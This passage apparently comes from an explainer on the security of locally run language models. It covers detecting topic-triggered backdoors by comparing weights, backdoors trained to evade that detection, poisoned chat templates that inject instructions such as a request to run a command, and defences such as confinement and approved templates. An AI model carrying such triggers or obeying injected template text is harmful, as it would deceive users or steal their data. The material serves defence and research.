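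Backdoors triggered by a topic are harder to find than those triggered by a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second model, made that text stand out, but the text would not have set off the backdoor.

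Khilar's method checks a suspect model without running it. It compares the model's weights with those of the original it came from and looks for tokens whose effect has changed unusually. A few clean models trained from the same original show how much change is normal. For the example above, the method picked out "ledger" from all 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models were tiny, with a few hundred million weights each. When Khilar trained backdoors to avoid the method, it found none of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

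Comparing weights also tends to become less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites a method for detecting poisoned model add-ons. It scored a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Khilar also quotes *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The report covers a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies.

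Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that used a model's internal activity to identify almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave, but only in models that researchers had built for the purpose. Such detectors could one day run inside a runtime and interrupt a reply. For now, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a large model is clean, especially if its maker knew which scan to expect.

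### Limiting what a model can do

If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is malicious, developers can instead limit the harm it could do. Runtimes could confine the model, start without tools, show users the template, or use their own template, each of which stops different attacks.

| Measure | Mir2k's request to run a command | timdedid's order to an agent | Trigger in the weights of a chatbot | Trigger in the weights of an agent |
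|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confine the runtime and any agent | No | Limits the damage | No | Limits the damage |
| Give the model no tools by default | No | Yes, until the user adds tools | No | Yes, until the user adds tools |
| Show what the template adds | Only if the user understands it | Only if the user understands it | No | No |
| Use the runtime's own template | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Confining the program that runs a model has almost no downside if the model only chats. But confinement couldn't have stopped Mir2k, because users who paste a command into PowerShell run it outside the confined program, with all their usual permissions.

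Agents are harder to confine because they need access to files and often the network. ThreatRoundup recommends running them in a disposable virtual machine, away from the user's real accounts. This takes extra setup, and the user still has to decide which files to copy in and which results to take out. A virtual machine would not have prevented the login theft in Fogel and colleagues' coding test, because the harmful script was part of the application that the developer wanted.

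Withholding tools makes orders such as timdedid's harmless, since a model that can't run anything can only print text. But the program is less useful until the user turns tools on, and the user then has to decide again whether that is safe. An agent can ask before each action, but a long task may involve dozens of requests, and people who see too many warnings start to dismiss them. Narrower permissions would require fewer decisions. If the shopping agent had been able to contact only the shop and its payment company, it couldn't have sent the card details anywhere else. However, someone would have to maintain the lists of allowed contacts, and such rules wouldn't help when the harmful action is one the agent is supposed to take, such as editing a web page.

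**Showing the template** gives the teacher about 250 lines of Jinja, and the attack may take up fewer than ten of them. Pillar Security also found that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one. A runtime could compare the file's template with the original developer's and show only the differences. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they warn that organisations often have good reasons to change a template, so the comparison would raise many false alarms. The text that a template adds to her conversation would be easier for the teacher to understand. Showing this text would have made Mir2k's message visible from the start, but legitimate templates also add text, so she would have to judge which additions were normal.

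**Using the runtime's own template** stops both November attacks without requiring her to do anything. Llama.cpp already lets users supply a reviewed template in place of the one in the file. But each family of models needs its own layout, and Fogel and colleagues cite research in which models given the wrong layout became more willing to answer harmful requests. The runtime's developers would therefore have to prepare a template for every family, and users would have to wait to use some new models.

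Reviewing every template looks feasible. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, but only 3,130 different templates among them. If a reviewer spent an hour on each template, the job would take one person a little over a year and a half. Hubs and runtimes could then share a list of approved templates and accept any file whose template exactly matched one on the list. Attackers can disguise a poisoned template to get past a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, but disguise wouldn't help it match an approved template. A hobbyist with a new template would have to wait for a review, or users could choose to run it anyway.

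### The browser comparison

People open web pages from strangers every day, and most pages contain programs that the browser runs immediately. Nobody expects users to read that code first. The browser confines it, so a page can't open the user's documents or read their bank's page in another tab, and it needs permission to use the camera or location. Internet Explorer used to let pages install ordinary Windows programs, called ActiveX controls, if the user agreed, and attackers regularly persuaded people to agree.

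A model that only chats could follow the same rules more easily than a web page, because it doesn't need an internet connection. Confining such a model and using an approved template would bring the risk to the user's computer close to that of visiting an unfamiliar website.

The comparison fits agents less well. Browsers can keep websites apart because they track which site each piece of code came from. A language model receives its system message, the user's question and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish the parts that have the authority to instruct it. People also use agents because they can work across boundaries, for example by reading an email and then paying the bill it contains. An agent is more like a browser extension with access to every site. Besides confining extensions, browser makers review them and remove malicious ones,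 as a hub could do with models.

Browsers also don't stop a page from misleading users, so ClickFix works even in a fully updated browser. A confined chatbot can likewise give a false answer about Tesla's childhood or recommend one company's savings account every time. The teacher can reduce this risk by choosing models from publishers and converters with a reputation to lose, and by checking important answers elsewhere.
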